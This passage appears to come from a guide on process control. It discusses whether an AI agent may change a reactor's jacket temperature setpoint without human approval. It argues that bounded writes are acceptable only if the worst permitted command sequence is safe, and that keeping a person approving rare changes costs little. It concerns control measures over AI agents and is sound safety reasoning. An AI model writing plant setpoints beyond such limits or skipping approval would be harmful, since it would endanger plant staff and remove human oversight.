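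Much of the disagreement is about whether an engineer can show that the worst series of permitted commands is tolerable. If the engineer can, the plant's safety depends little on the agent's judgement, and bounded writes are reasonable. For the jacket temperature of the heat-releasing reactor, the range of 40 to 80 °C fails this test because the contents run away above 67 °C. The engineer would have to narrow the range or keep the agent read-only.

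The benefit of letting the agent write without approval has to justify the work of setting and testing the limits. A reactor setpoint changes a few times an hour at most, so a person can decide on each change, and removing the approval step would save little.
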